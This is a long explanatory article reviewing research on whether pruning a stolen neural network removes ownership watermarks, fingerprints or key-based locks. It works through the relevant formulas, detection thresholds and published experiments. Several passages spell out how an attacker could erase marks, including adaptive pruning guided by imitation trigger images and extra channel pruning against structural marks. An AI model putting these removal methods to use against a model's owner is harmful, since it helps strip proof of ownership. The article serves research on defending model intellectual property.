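# Pruning as an attack on neural network watermarks, fingerprints and locks

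## What protects a model, and what does pruning change?

A neural network computes its answers from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the answers are good. Pruning sets some of these weights to zero or deletes whole units of the network. Engineers prune networks to make them smaller and cheaper to run, usually with a modest loss of accuracy. The owner of a network may have hidden a mark in the weights that proves where the network came from, or a lock that spoils its answers for anyone without a key. Someone who has copied the network can prune the copy, hoping to remove the mark or lock while keeping the network useful.

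Private models sometimes leak. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large language model, miqu-1-70b, to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model and that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) cites this case along with that of the Llama3-V team, which in 2024 released a model derived from another group's work without credit and withdrew it after public scrutiny.

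Suppose a company downloads a leaked model file, sets half of the weights to zero and sells the resulting model's answers under a new name. The developer must then recognise a damaged copy, often with no more access than a paying customer. If the developer locked the model before it leaked, the company has the problem instead, because it gets bad answers even with the complete file.

### Watermarks, fingerprints and locks

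A white-box watermark is an ownership mark that the owner reads from a model's weights or from its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, proposed what was, to their knowledge, the first watermark for a deep network. They took one layer of an image classifier, averaged its filters (the small grids of weights that scan an image for patterns) into a single vector *w*, and multiplied that vector by a secret matrix *X* of random numbers. Each row of the matrix yields one bit of the owner's message:

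bit *j* = 1 if Σᵢ *X*ⱼᵢ*w*ᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

During training, an extra penalty pushes each of these sums towards the sign that matches the message. Large networks have many sets of weights that perform about equally well, so training can find one that also encodes the message. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, the test error was 7.97% with a 256-bit message and 8.04% without one. To check a suspect copy, the owner applies *X* to its weights and counts the matching bits. The owner needs access to the weights to do this, and a company that sells only the model's answers has no reason to provide it.

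A year later, *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) avoided that requirement with a backdoor, a learned response to secret inputs in a network that otherwise behaves normally. In the paper's formal definition, a backdoored model answers an ordinary input wrongly with probability at most ε, and gives a secret input something other than its assigned answer with probability at most ε. Adi and colleagues used the backdoor, which security researchers had known as a form of sabotage, as a signature, so their method is a trigger-based watermark.

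The secret inputs, called the trigger set, were 100 abstract images with randomly drawn labels, such as "automobile". Every batch of training data included two of these images. The marked networks gave all 100 images their assigned labels. Unmarked networks did so for 7% of the images when trained on CIFAR-10 and 1% when trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.81% for networks trained with the mark from the start and 93.42% for unmarked networks.

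The owner of such a model can check a suspect copy by sending the trigger set through its public interface and computing the trigger recall, which is the share of the set that the copy answers as the original was trained to. But anyone could collect a hundred unusual answers from a stranger's model and present them as a trigger set. To prevent this, Adi and colleagues have the owner publish in advance a cryptographic commitment that fixes the trigger set without revealing it.

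The vocabulary is less settled for language models. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprint" for any feature that identifies a model's origin, including trigger-based watermarks. An embedded fingerprint of this kind works like the abstract images. The owner trains the model to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt, and later sends the prompt to the suspect model. An intrinsic fingerprint needs no such training, because the owner compares properties that the model already has. HuRef, for example, computes quantities from the weights that stay the same if the weights are reordered, and REEF compares the activations of two models on the same inputs. Methods like these need the suspect model's weights, which *From Construction to Injection* (2025) describes as a common limitation of intrinsic fingerprints.

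Some intrinsic fingerprints can be checked without the suspect model's weights. TRAP, for example, searches for a string of text that makes the owner's model give a chosen answer while other models answer at random. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) classes it as semi-black-box because the search requires the source model's weights, which the owner has, but the check requires only queries to the suspect model. An intrinsic fingerprint also has no added component for an attacker to remove.

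Watermarks and fingerprints don't stop a thief from using the model. They help only after the owner has found a suspect copy and tested it. A lock acts earlier, without the owner having to check or access the copy. In *Authority Backdoor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a lock by reversing the usual backdoor, so that the trigger produces correct outputs instead of wrong ones. They trained an image classifier on pictures carrying a small pattern derived from the owner's hardware, with correct labels, and on similar pictures without the pattern, with random wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, the authorised accuracy, measured with the pattern, was 94.13%, and the unauthorised accuracy was 6.02%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Other locks put the key inside the network. In *DNNShield*, Stang, Krauß and Dmitrienko (2024) describe passport layers, which are extra layers whose parameters become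 entangled with the rest of the network during training, so that the network performs poorly without them.

A thief's gain from destroying the hidden behaviour depends on whether the classifier needs that behaviour to answer correctly. A watermarked classifier does not need its response to the trigger set, so it loses nothing useful when that response is removed. A locked classifier answers correctly only in response to a secret input, the key. If pruning removes only that response, the classifier answers badly with or without the key.

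### How pruning works

Every pruning method scores the units of a network and sets the lowest-scoring ones to zero. The person pruning chooses the sparsity, which is the fraction of units to remove. Many people then fine-tune the network, training the remaining weights briefly to recover lost accuracy. The methods differ in how they score units and in what counts as a unit.

Magnitude pruning scores a weight by its absolute value, on the assumption that weights near zero contribute least. At a sparsity of 50%, it does the following to a vector of six weights:

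| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.70 | 0.10 |
| Score | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| After pruning | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.70 | 0 |

A neuron, the basic computing unit of a network, multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. If all six inputs equal 1, pruning only lowers the sum from 0.67 to 0.60. If the sixth input is 10 and the others are still 1, the sum falls from 1.57 to 0.60. An attacker hopes that the trigger resembles the second case, an unusual input that acts through small weights, but this is not guaranteed.

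Random pruning removes weights regardless of their values. In the example it might remove the three largest weights and leave a sum of 0.07. Papers use similar names for these different operations. Uchida and colleagues used "parameter pruning" for removing the smallest weights first, and tried random and largest-first removal for comparison. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), which compared eleven watermarking schemes for image classifiers, used "weight pruning" for removing weights at random until each layer reached a set sparsity. At 60% sparsity, the random pruning in *SoK* therefore does much more damage than Uchida's smallest-first pruning.

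In activation-based pruning, the attacker runs ordinary inputs through the network, records how strongly each neuron responds, and removes the neurons that respond least. Fine-Pruning, a method designed against malicious backdoors, does this and then fine-tunes the network. Its rationale is that the network must store its response to secret inputs somewhere, probably in neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs. This makes it a form of targeted pruning, which aims to remove the units thought to carry the protection. Random and magnitude pruning are untargeted because they use no estimate of where the protection is.

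Xu and colleagues also list Taylor pruning among the methods for language models. It uses gradients to estimate how much the model's error would grow if a given unit were removed. Wanda, from 2023, scores each weight by its absolute value times the typical size of its input, so the weight of 0.10 above would survive if its input were usually ten times as large as the other weights' inputs. SparseGPT, also from 2023, scores each weight by how much removing it would disturb the layer's output, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

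Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, as in the table. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, channels, attention heads or matrix rows, so if the six weights all fed one neuron, they would all be kept or all be removed. Deleting whole rows shrinks the matrices and makes the network faster on ordinary hardware, while the scattered zeros from unstructured pruning leave the matrices the same size. An attacker who also wants a smaller, faster model therefore has a reason to prefer structured pruning, regardless of its effect on the watermark.

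The optional fine-tuning after pruning complicates the evidence, because fine-tuning alone can weaken a mark. Xu and colleagues point out that this may happen even when nobody intends it. If a mark disappears after a model is pruned and fine-tuned, a comparison with fine-tuning alone is needed to show whether the pruning mattered.

### What counts as a successful attack

Pruning requires access to the weights, so somebody who can only query a model cannot prune it. Stang and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the architecture and weights and can change both, but lacks the original training data, because an attacker who had it could train a new model instead of stealing one. Lukas and colleagues reason similarly about labelled data, and give attackers who modify a model a third of the training set. Magnitude pruning alone can be done without data, while activation-based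 pruning needs a sample of ordinary inputs.

The attacker does not have the owner's secret, whether that is the matrix *X*, the trigger set or the key to a lock. After each round of pruning a watermarked model, the attacker can therefore measure the model's ordinary accuracy but not the watermark, and so cannot tell when to stop. With a locked model, the attacker needs only a few labelled examples to see whether pruning has improved its answers.

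Adi and colleagues observe that setting all weights to zero removes any watermark but also destroys the model. A useful definition of removal must therefore also limit the loss of accuracy. Lukas and colleagues count a watermark as removed if its score falls below a decision threshold, the lowest score at which the owner's claim is accepted, and the model loses no more than five percentage points of ordinary accuracy. This limit is common but fairly generous, since a classifier that drops from 94% to 89% accuracy makes almost twice as many mistakes.

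The threshold has to allow for matches that occur by chance. When Uchida and colleagues read a 256-bit message from a network that did not contain it, 53.1% of the bits were wrong, so nearly half matched by chance. Lukas and colleagues estimated this effect for every scheme. They generated 100 random keys of 100 bits or images each, tested them on unmarked models (30 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes), and fitted a normal curve to the number of matches. They then set the threshold so that an unmarked model would have a 5% chance of exceeding it.

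This gave a threshold of 15.04% for the scheme of Adi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, and 57.98% for that of Uchida and colleagues. Both figures follow approximately from random guessing. A model that guesses among ten classes matches an average of 10 out of 100 random labels, with a standard deviation of 3. About 5% of such models score more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, which is just under 15 matches. For 100 random bits, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so the same calculation gives about 58.

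So a pruned copy whose trigger recall has dropped from 100% to 20% still counts as watermarked under this test. The attacker has to bring recall down almost to the level of chance. The result also depends on how many false claims the owner will tolerate. A 5% error rate is high for an accusation of theft, and lowering it to one in a thousand raises the threshold to about 19%. A copy with 17% trigger recall would then no longer count as watermarked, though it would at the 5% rate. The normal approximation is also inaccurate when matches are rare. On ImageNet, the threshold for the scheme of Adi and colleagues was 0.66%, less than one match in 100, so one chance match would support a claim. Models that guess evenly among a thousand classes would produce at least one match in nearly 10% of trials.

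Owners can reduce the role of luck when they design the secret inputs. In *BlackMarks*, Chen, Darvish Rouhani and Koushanfar (2019) generated ten times as many trigger images as they needed and trained several unmarked models for comparison. They kept only the images that the marked model answered as intended and the unmarked models did not. They also list pruning, fine-tuning and embedding a second watermark over the first as three attacks that any watermark should withstand at a minimum.

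Work on fingerprints often does not use a fixed threshold. *Reading Between the Lines* scores each method by the area under a curve that covers all possible thresholds. This area equals the probability that a model derived from the owner's model scores higher than an unrelated one. It is convenient for comparing methods, but a high average across many models does not show whether an owner could prove that a particular pruned copy came from their model.

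Locks need a different measurement. Yang and colleagues compute an attacker's gain as the accuracy reached without the legitimate key minus the accuracy of the unaltered locked model, which for pruning is the rise in unauthorised accuracy. The starting point matters, because a rise from 6% to 10% on CIFAR-10 only brings the model up to the level of guessing. A thief who wants the model's full value has to get close to 94%. Authorised accuracy does not directly matter to someone without the key. If pruning lowers it to 10% and leaves unauthorised accuracy unchanged, it has removed the backdoor without giving the thief a model worth selling.

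## Does pruning erase a watermark written into the weights?

Pruning usually does not erase a watermark written into the weights. In most published experiments, a white-box watermark spread across many weights stays readable until pruning has ruined the network's accuracy on its ordinary task. But if a mark depends on a few small weights, pruning can erase it with little loss of accuracy. The effect of structured pruning is less clear, because most of the experiments set individual weights to zero without changing the network's shape.

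### Why small weights matter little

Uchida and colleagues read each bit from the sign of Σᵢ *X*ⱼᵢ*w*ᵢ, where *w* is the average of one layer's filters and *X* is the secret random matrix. Averaging makes the reading independent of the order of the filters, which is arbitrary. The layer they marked for their pruning experiment had 64 filters of 576 weights each, so *w* had 576 numbers to carry a 256-bit message.

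The penalty they add during training is 0.01 times the following embedding loss:

*E* = −Σⱼ [*b*ⱼ log *y*ⱼ + (1 − *b*ⱼ) log(1 − *y*ⱼ)], where *y*ⱼ = σ(Σᵢ *X*ⱼᵢ*w*ᵢ)

Here *b*ⱼ is the bit the owner wants, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a bit that should be 1, the loss is 0.69 when the sum is 0, 0.13 when it is 2 and 0.007 when it is 5. Training therefore keeps pushing the sum away from zero even after it has the right sign. The sum's final distance from zero is the bit's margin, and pruning flips the bit only if it moves the sum back past zero.

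Suppose an attacker sets a group *S* of the numbers in *w* to zero. The sum for bit *j* then changes by

Δⱼ = −Σ *X*ⱼᵢ*w*ᵢ, added up over every *i* in *S*.

The bit flips only if this change moves the sum towards zero by more than the margin. Whether that happens can depend on which weights are removed, as the six weights from the earlier pruning example show (0.90, −0.05, 0.40, 0.02, −0.70 and 0.10). Let one row of *X* be 1.2, 0.8, 0.5, −1.5, −0.3 and −0.9. The products add up to 1.33, so the bit is 1. Removing the three weights smallest in magnitude changes the sum to 1.49 and leaves the bit at 1, but removing the three largest changes the sum to −0.16 and the bit to 0.

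With hundreds of weights, the typical size of the change is easy to estimate. If the entries of *X* are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, as in Uchida's scheme, and the attacker chooses *S* without knowing them, then Δⱼ has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the sum of *w*ᵢ² over *S*. So the damage depends on the squares of the removed weights, and small weights have very small squares. For normally distributed weights centred on zero, the smallest fraction *q* of them holds a share *q* − 2*t*φ(*t*) of the total sum of squares, where *t* is the cut-off in standard deviations and φ is the height of the normal curve. This gives the following shares:

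| Sparsity | Share of the sum of squares removed, smallest first | Share removed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 50% |
| 65% | 17% | 65% |
| 80% | 35% | 80% |
| 90% | 56% | 90% |

By this measure, removing the smallest 80% of the weights does less harm to the mark than removing a random half.

The table illustrates a single weight vector, and real networks depart from its assumptions. Trained weights need not follow a normal curve. Training also fits *w* to *X*, so the two are no longer independent, and removing each weight tends to reduce the margin slightly. On average, removing 17% of the sum of squares also shrinks the sum itself by about 17%. Uchida and colleagues also zeroed single weights before averaging the filters, while the table's calculation removes entries after averaging.

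### Marks that draw on many weights

In 2017 Uchida and colleagues pruned their marked layer on CIFAR-10 and read the message again. When they removed the smallest weights first, all 256 bits were still correct at 65% sparsity, and two were wrong at 80%. The embedding loss rose faster when they removed weights at random or started with the largest, as expected from the calculation. Even at 95% sparsity, many of the values *y*ⱼ were still close to 1, the value they had after embedding. For comparison, a well-known compression method had removed between 16% and 78% of the weights in the convolutional layers of two standard image classifiers.

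The experiment has two weaknesses. Uchida and colleagues pruned only the marked layer and did not report the pruned network's accuracy, so the result does not show how well the model would still work after such an attack. They also embedded a message made up entirely of ones. Their extraction rule counts a sum of exactly zero as a 1, so a layer with every weight set to zero would yield the whole message without error. A message of random zeros and ones would avoid this problem.

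Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, pruned the watermarked layer at random, which the table above suggests is much more damaging than removing the smallest weights. Uchida's scheme and their own, NeuralMark, were still highly resistant on two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18.

NeuralMark turns a secret key into a 256-bit message with a hash function, a one-way scrambling of the key. The message also selects the weights that will carry it. The owner repeats the message along the layer and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1, about half of them. Four rounds of this leave roughly a sixteenth of the layer. This selection protects against forged and overwritten marks. To protect against pruning, the owner then averages groups of the selected weights before multiplying by the secret matrix.

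Yao and colleagues tested this step by leaving it out. The table shows the share of the message they recovered from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and the network's accuracy. Before pruning, a marked network had an accuracy of 76.34%.

| Random sparsity in the marked layer | Bits recovered with averaging | Accuracy | Bits recovered without averaging | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 69.86% | 90.62% | 71.82% |
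| 60% | 99.21% | 43.88% | 78.51% | 57.50% |
| 80% | 99.21% | 9.85% | 69.92% | 16.14% |

The difference is probably because random pruning shrinks the averages of large groups of weights by about the same factor, so sums of those averages keep their sign. At 80% pruning, each average falls to about a fifth of its value, and so does each sum. The averages of small groups shrink less evenly, which can flip bits. Consistent with this, Yao and colleagues found slightly weaker resistance with six or eight rounds of selection, which leave fewer weights to average. Averaging also helps Uchida's scheme, where each entry of *w* is an average over 64 filters.

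The version without averaging also shows how much the decision threshold affects whether a watermark counts as removed. Yao and colleagues require 88.28% of the bits to match, a level that a random message would reach less than once in 10³⁷ attempts. At 60% sparsity, 78.51% match, so the watermark counts as removed, even though this is still about nine standard deviations above the 50% expected by chance. Even the 69.92% recovered at 80% sparsity would easily exceed the threshold of about 55% that gives a 5% rate of false claims for 256 bits.

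In any case, the attacker gains little. With averaging, pruning to 40% sparsity lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, more than the usual five-point limit, and removes none of the watermark's bits. Yao and colleagues also watermarked two small language models, GPT-2-S and GPT-2-M, but their pruning results are for image classifiers.

*RIGA* (2019) replaces the secret matrix with a small neural network, trained together with the marked model to turn the marked layer's weights into the owner's message. In tests on a digit classifier and a face classifier, a 256-bit message survived magnitude pruning at up to 99% sparsity. In a food-review classifier, about 20% of the bits were wrong at 95% sparsity, but the classifier's accuracy had already fallen from about 83% to around 40%.

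More surprisingly, bit errors in the first two models remained negligible even after more than 95% of the weights had been removed, largest first. *RIGA*'s explanation is that no particular subset of the weights holds much of the mark. That is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. The smallest 5% of normally distributed weights hold less than 0.01% of the sum of squares, so a linear reading like Uchida's would have almost nothing left to use.

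Another possible explanation is that the trained reader returns the owner's message for almost any weights close to zero, whoever trained the model. The reader learned to reject ordinary unmarked models, and it recovered only an extremely blurred logo from a second owner's model, but neither check involved pruned weights. Running the reader on a heavily pruned model that never carried the mark would show which explanation is right.

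### Marks in the activations

A white-box watermark can also sit in the activations. *DeepSigns* (Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) chooses one or more classes of images, runs a small sample of their training images through the network, and averages the activations in one layer. It multiplies this average by a secret random matrix and reads the bits much as Uchida and colleagues do. Two extra terms in the training loss keep the activations of each class close together and push their averages towards values that encode the message.

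To attack the mark, they removed the smallest weights in each layer and then fine-tuned the rest to recover accuracy. The mark survived up to 90% sparsity on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and up to 99% on CIFAR-10. Where pruning did cause substantial bit errors, the network had also lost much of its accuracy. The final layer classifies images from the activations of the marked layer, which was the second to last, so pruning that badly distorts the class averages is likely to cause classification errors too.

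The evidence is weaker than the sparsity figures suggest, because two of the three networks carried only four-bit messages, which a random guess would match one time in sixteen. The third, a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, carried 128 bits and is the more convincing test.

Chen, Rouhani and colleagues (2018) used that network to compare the two approaches in *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques*. They embedded 128 bits with each method and applied magnitude pruning. Both marks withstood a wide range of sparsities, and Uchida's was slightly more robust. The researchers belonged to the group behind DeepSigns, so they had no obvious reason to favour Uchida's scheme.

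A watermark that survives pruning may not survive other attacks. *RIGA* confirms that embedding a second watermark over Uchida's can destroy the original. Weight shifting, another way of altering the weights, can also destroy it.

### Marks that depend on a few weights

This argument assumes that each bit depends on many weights. Uchida and colleagues also tried a version of *X* in which each bit depended on a single entry of *w*. The embedding loss after training was 0.12, compared with 0.0005 for the random matrix, and many weights grew so large that the mark was easy to notice. They used the random matrix for their robustness tests.

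Xue, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *ActiveGuard*, a system that also controls who can use a model, stored each symbol in a single weight. Their mark is a string of 13 digits at secret positions in one layer. A linear formula converts a weight *h* into a digit *d*. For LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, the formula is

*d* = (180/7)*h* − 18/7,

rounded to the nearest whole number. A weight of 0.10 therefore stands for 0, and a weight of 0.45 stands for 9. A weight that pruning has set to zero gives about −2.6, which rounds to −3 and matches no digit. Verification requires all 13 digits to be correct, so losing a single marked weight is enough to make it fail.

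Xue and colleagues applied magnitude pruning to LeNet-5 with two marks. The first, 1234567890210, contains six digits of 2 or less, which correspond to small weights, and the second, 3876876994865, contains none. They also put the first mark in a wide residual network. The table gives the accuracy and verification results.

| Sparsity | LeNet-5, first mark | LeNet-5, second mark | Wide residual network, first mark |
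|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.15%, passed | 99.16%, passed | 91.46%, passed |
| 40% | 98.97%, passed | 99.06%, passed | 91.06%, passed |
| 50% | 98.89%, failed | 99.00%, passed | 90.28%, passed |
| 70% | 95.80%, failed | 98.75%, passed | 88.03%, passed |
| 90% | 68.38%, failed | 85.36%, passed | 48.35%, passed |

Pruning LeNet-5 to 50% sparsity removes the first mark and lowers accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. That loss is within any reasonable limit, and the attacker does not need to know where the mark is. The second mark survives 90% sparsity in the same kind of network, which suggests that the size of the marked weights explains the difference.

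The first mark also survived in the wide residual network. Xue and colleagues attribute its failure in LeNet-5 to that network having fewer weights. The conversion formula may also contribute, since a digit of 0 corresponds to a weight of 0.20 in the larger network.

The strict verification rule makes the failure look more complete than it probably was. According to Xue and colleagues, pruning 90% of LeNet-5 removes only the weights that stand for 0, 1 or 2. If that also holds for the network with the first mark, seven of its 13 digits are still readable. If an unrelated model matches each digit one time in ten, it would match seven or more of the 13 about once in 10,000 cases. An owner who accepted partial matches could therefore still have a strong claim even after the pruned network failed the official test.

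A mark can also depend on a few weights that matter a lot to the network. Yao and colleagues compared four schemes, including one they call GreedyMark, which stores the message in weights selected for their importance. It resisted random pruning less well than the other three, and they suggest this is because pruning removed some of these important weights. Magnitude pruning might damage the mark less if the important weights are also large, because it would remove them last.

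Owners who expect pruning to remove small weights can design a watermark around it. *Coded DNN Watermark* (Yasui, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022) describes a mark designed to resist pruning. It uses a constant weight code, in which every valid message contains the same number of ones. ("Weight" here means the number of ones in a message, not a network weight.) The owner can then encode each one as a large network weight and each zero as a small network weight. A small weight still reads as zero after pruning, and the owner can find the ones by taking the known number of largest weights. ActiveGuard's formula lacks this property because zero is outside the range of its digits.

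### Marks in the shape of the network

Structured pruning raises a different problem for a mark like Uchida's because it can shorten *w*. Deleting a filter from the marked layer leaves one fewer term in each average, but *w* still has 576 entries. Deleting a filter from the layer before it removes one of the marked layer's input channels and nine entries of *w*, so the secret matrix no longer fits. An owner who has the original model may be able to work out which channels are missing and fill the gaps with zeros, and the earlier calculation then applies again. Uchida and colleagues recognised that severe changes to a network's structure might make the mark undetectable, and left the question for future work.

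Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Watermarking to Deep Neural Networks via Network Channel Pruning*, store the message in the network's structure. The owner removes a fraction of the channels from each layer, always below 70%, and that fraction encodes the layer's bits. With one bit per layer, removing 17.5% of the channels stands for 0 and removing 52.5% stands for 1. With two or three bits per layer, the owner chooses among four or eight more closely spaced fractions. The owner then fine-tunes the network to recover accuracy. To read the message, the owner compares the number of channels in each layer of the suspect model with the number in the original, unmarked network.

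A VGG-19 network with 16 usable layers holds a message of 16 to 48 bits, and a ResNet-164 holds 162 to 486. Zhao and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which channels to remove. The better one scores each channel by the total size of its weights. With it, marking every layer lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by up to 3.25 points on CIFAR-100.

Unstructured pruning cannot damage this mark, because zeroing single weights leaves the number of channels unchanged. Zhao and colleagues conclude from this, without needing an experiment, that the mark is perfectly robust to weight pruning. They did not test further channel pruning, which can change the reading. Each fraction sits in the middle of an interval, and an attacker who removes enough additional channels pushes it into the next one. The formula implies that this takes about 17.5% of a layer's original channels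 with one bit per layer, 8.75% with two bits and 4.4% with three. For a three-bit layer that originally had 512 channels, that is about 22 more channels.

The attacker can do this without the owner's key, by removing some channels from every layer and fine-tuning the result. Varying the amount from layer to layer would help, since an owner might recognise an equal cut in every layer and correct for it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that storing more bits in a layer makes the mark less robust to structural changes. It is unknown how much accuracy the network would lose. At three bits per layer the loss may well be small, since their networks recovered most of their accuracy after losing about a third of their channels on average. With one bit per layer the attacker would have to remove many more channels, and a layer that had already lost 52.5% of its channels would be left with only 30%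 of the original number.

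## Does untargeted pruning erase a trigger-based watermark?

Untargeted pruning rarely erases a trigger-based watermark without also damaging the network. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee et al., 2021) tested it on 55 watermarked image classifiers. Trigger recall fell below 80% in only seven while the loss of ordinary accuracy stayed under 5%. Smaller studies mostly found the same, but some older results conflict, and there is little evidence on vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

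### How training embeds the response

Uchida's white-box mark is a sum over the weights of one layer, so it is easy to estimate how much of it a given cut removes. The answer to a trigger image has no such simple formula, because it depends on every layer the image passes through. The owner creates it by ordinary training. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, describe this as a search for the weights

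θ* = arg min L(*y*, *f*(*x*; θ)), with *x* taken from both the training set and the trigger set.

Here *f*(*x*; θ) is the output of a network with weights θ for image *x*, and L is the penalty for a wrong or uncertain output. The target label *y* is the true label for an ordinary image and the owner's chosen label for a trigger image. The formula does not reserve particular weights for the trigger images.

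Training may use each trigger image far more often than each ordinary image. Adi and colleagues put two of their 100 abstract images in every batch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 100, one pass through the data would show the network each ordinary image once and each trigger image ten times. As with Uchida's mark, training keeps adjusting the weights after the network gives the right answer, which makes the network more confident in that answer.

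That confidence helps the answer survive pruning. A classifier computes a score for every class and picks the highest. For a trigger image, let the margin *m* be the score of the assigned label minus the highest other score. If an attacker sets a group *S* of weights to zero, the margin changes by approximately

Δ*m* ≈ −Σ θᵢ · ∂*m*/∂θᵢ, added up over every *i* in *S*,

where ∂*m*/∂θᵢ is the rate at which the margin grows as weight *i* increases. The answer changes only if Δ*m* is negative and larger in size than *m*. Each term contains the weight itself, so removing a small weight usually changes little, and many small changes in different directions partly cancel. The estimate becomes unreliable at high sparsity, when damage in one layer distorts the input to the next.

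Suppose a network gives the assigned label a probability of 99% and a single rival 1%, a margin of ln(99/1), or about 4.6. If pruning shifts margins by normally distributed amounts with mean zero and standard deviation 1.5, this answer has about a 0.1% chance of changing. An image with a margin of 1 has about a 25% chance. The same calculation applies to ordinary images, so pruning first changes the answers with the smallest margins, whether or not they belong to the watermark.

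A trigger response should therefore disappear early only if its margins are unusually small or depend unusually heavily on small weights. An attacker might hope for the second because, in *BlackMarks*, Chen and colleagues deliberately look for unused space in the network to hold their trigger response, and pruning is meant to remove whatever a network does not use. But magnitude pruning leaves large weights alone, including any that matter little for ordinary images.

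*X-Mark* (2026), which marks a medical image dataset so that models trained on it respond to certain inputs, gives some support to the margin explanation. The response survived activation-based pruning of the last convolutional layer at every rate up to 98%, while ordinary accuracy gradually fell. The paper attributes this to higher predicted probabilities for watermarked images than for ordinary ones.

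### Fifty-five watermarked classifiers

Lee and colleagues embedded 11 trigger-based watermarks in models for each of five datasets, and pruned each model to six sparsity levels from 5% to 80%. For each model, they took the lowest trigger recall among the pruned versions that had lost less than 5% accuracy. This measure favours the attacker, who cannot see trigger recall and so would not know which version to pick.

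Even so, 48 of the 55 models kept a recall of at least 80%. Only two fell below 40%:

| Watermark and dataset | Trigger recall before pruning | Lowest recall within the accuracy limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSigns, MNIST | 100% | 39% |
| Entangled watermark, CIFAR-10 | 15.54% | below 40% |

The second case provides almost no evidence about pruning. Entangled watermarking trains the network to process trigger images and ordinary images in similar ways, and that training had barely worked in this model. Pruning therefore reduced a working watermark to a recall below 40% in only one model.

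That model carried the trigger-based version of DeepSigns. Its owner assigns random labels to random images, trains the network on them, and keeps only the images that the marked network classifies as assigned and the unmarked network does not. A recall of 39% is a large drop, but it may still be enough to identify a stolen copy. With 100 trigger images and ten classes, the owner's claim would succeed because 39% is far above the 15% threshold that Lukas and colleagues calculated.

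On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, pruning produced many more low recalls, but most came from models that had lost more accuracy than the limit allows. Counting them as successful removals would greatly overstate how well pruning works for someone who wants to use the stolen model.

Lee and colleagues still do not consider these watermarks safe. They argue that the leading schemes fail to prove ownership, and that earlier evaluations did not reveal this because they included too few attacks and left out attackers who know how the watermark works. When Lee and colleagues tried six standard attacks, each of the 11 schemes failed against at least two.

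### Pruning with imitation trigger images

The attacker in the adaptive tests knows which scheme the owner used but does not have the trigger images. The attacker imitates them with autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and rebuild it. The attacker then runs the imitations and some ordinary images through the stolen model and compares the activations in its fully connected layers, where every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The differences determine which weights to prune.

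Using imitations of the trigger images to guide pruning makes the attack targeted, and it can work only if the imitations activate roughly the same parts of the network as the real images. *SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a watermarked network often responds to "approximate keys", altered versions of the secret pattern that still produce the owner's answer. When every trigger image carries the same logo and the same label, an imitation of the logo may be enough.

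Adi's abstract images are probably harder to imitate usefully. Each has its own randomly drawn label, so a new abstract image in the same style has no particular correct label, and the activations it causes may not reveal which weights produce any of the original images' labels.

The network's architecture also limits the attack. A standard ResNet-18 for ten classes has about 11 million weights, but its only fully connected layer has 512 inputs and ten outputs, or 5,120 weights. Pruning that layer can change how the network turns its final activations into a class, but doesn't affect any earlier computation. Older designs such as VGG-16 often have larger fully connected layers, so the attacker has more weights to prune.

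Lee and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks broke all 11 schemes. Pruning was only one of those attacks, so the result does not mean that adaptive pruning alone removed every watermark.

### Conflicting results from 2018

Before this study, Chen and colleagues had compared trigger-based watermarks from four sources in the same 2018 paper that tested white-box marks. They applied magnitude pruning to a small CIFAR-10 network and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, using 20 trigger images per model. They tested Adi's scheme, DeepSigns, one scheme by Merrer and colleagues, and three by Zhang and colleagues. Merrer's triggers are slightly altered images close to the boundary between two classes. Zhang's are noise images, images from an unrelated dataset, or training images with added content such as a logo.

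DeepSigns stayed detectable over a wide range of sparsities in both the small CIFAR-10 network and the ImageNet network. Merrer's and Adi's watermarks did worse in the CIFAR-10 network than in the ImageNet one. Merrer's may have done worse there because its trigger images lie near class boundaries, where a small change in the scores is enough to change the predicted class.

The paper's results for Zhang's schemes are contradictory. According to the main text, they kept high detection rates in both networks, and the noise images did best. According to the figure captions, the detection rate was zero for the version with added content on CIFAR-10 and for all three versions on ImageNet. The paper is therefore weak evidence on whether these schemes survive pruning.

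Even at a detection rate of zero, pruned models could still respond to the trigger images. Zhang and colleagues had set no decision threshold, so Chen and colleagues required 16 of the 20 trigger images (80%) to match. A ten-class model guessing at random would reach that threshold less than once in a trillion attempts, and five matches would be enough if a 5% rate of false claims were acceptable. The test would therefore miss a pruned model with 15 matches, despite overwhelming evidence of copying.

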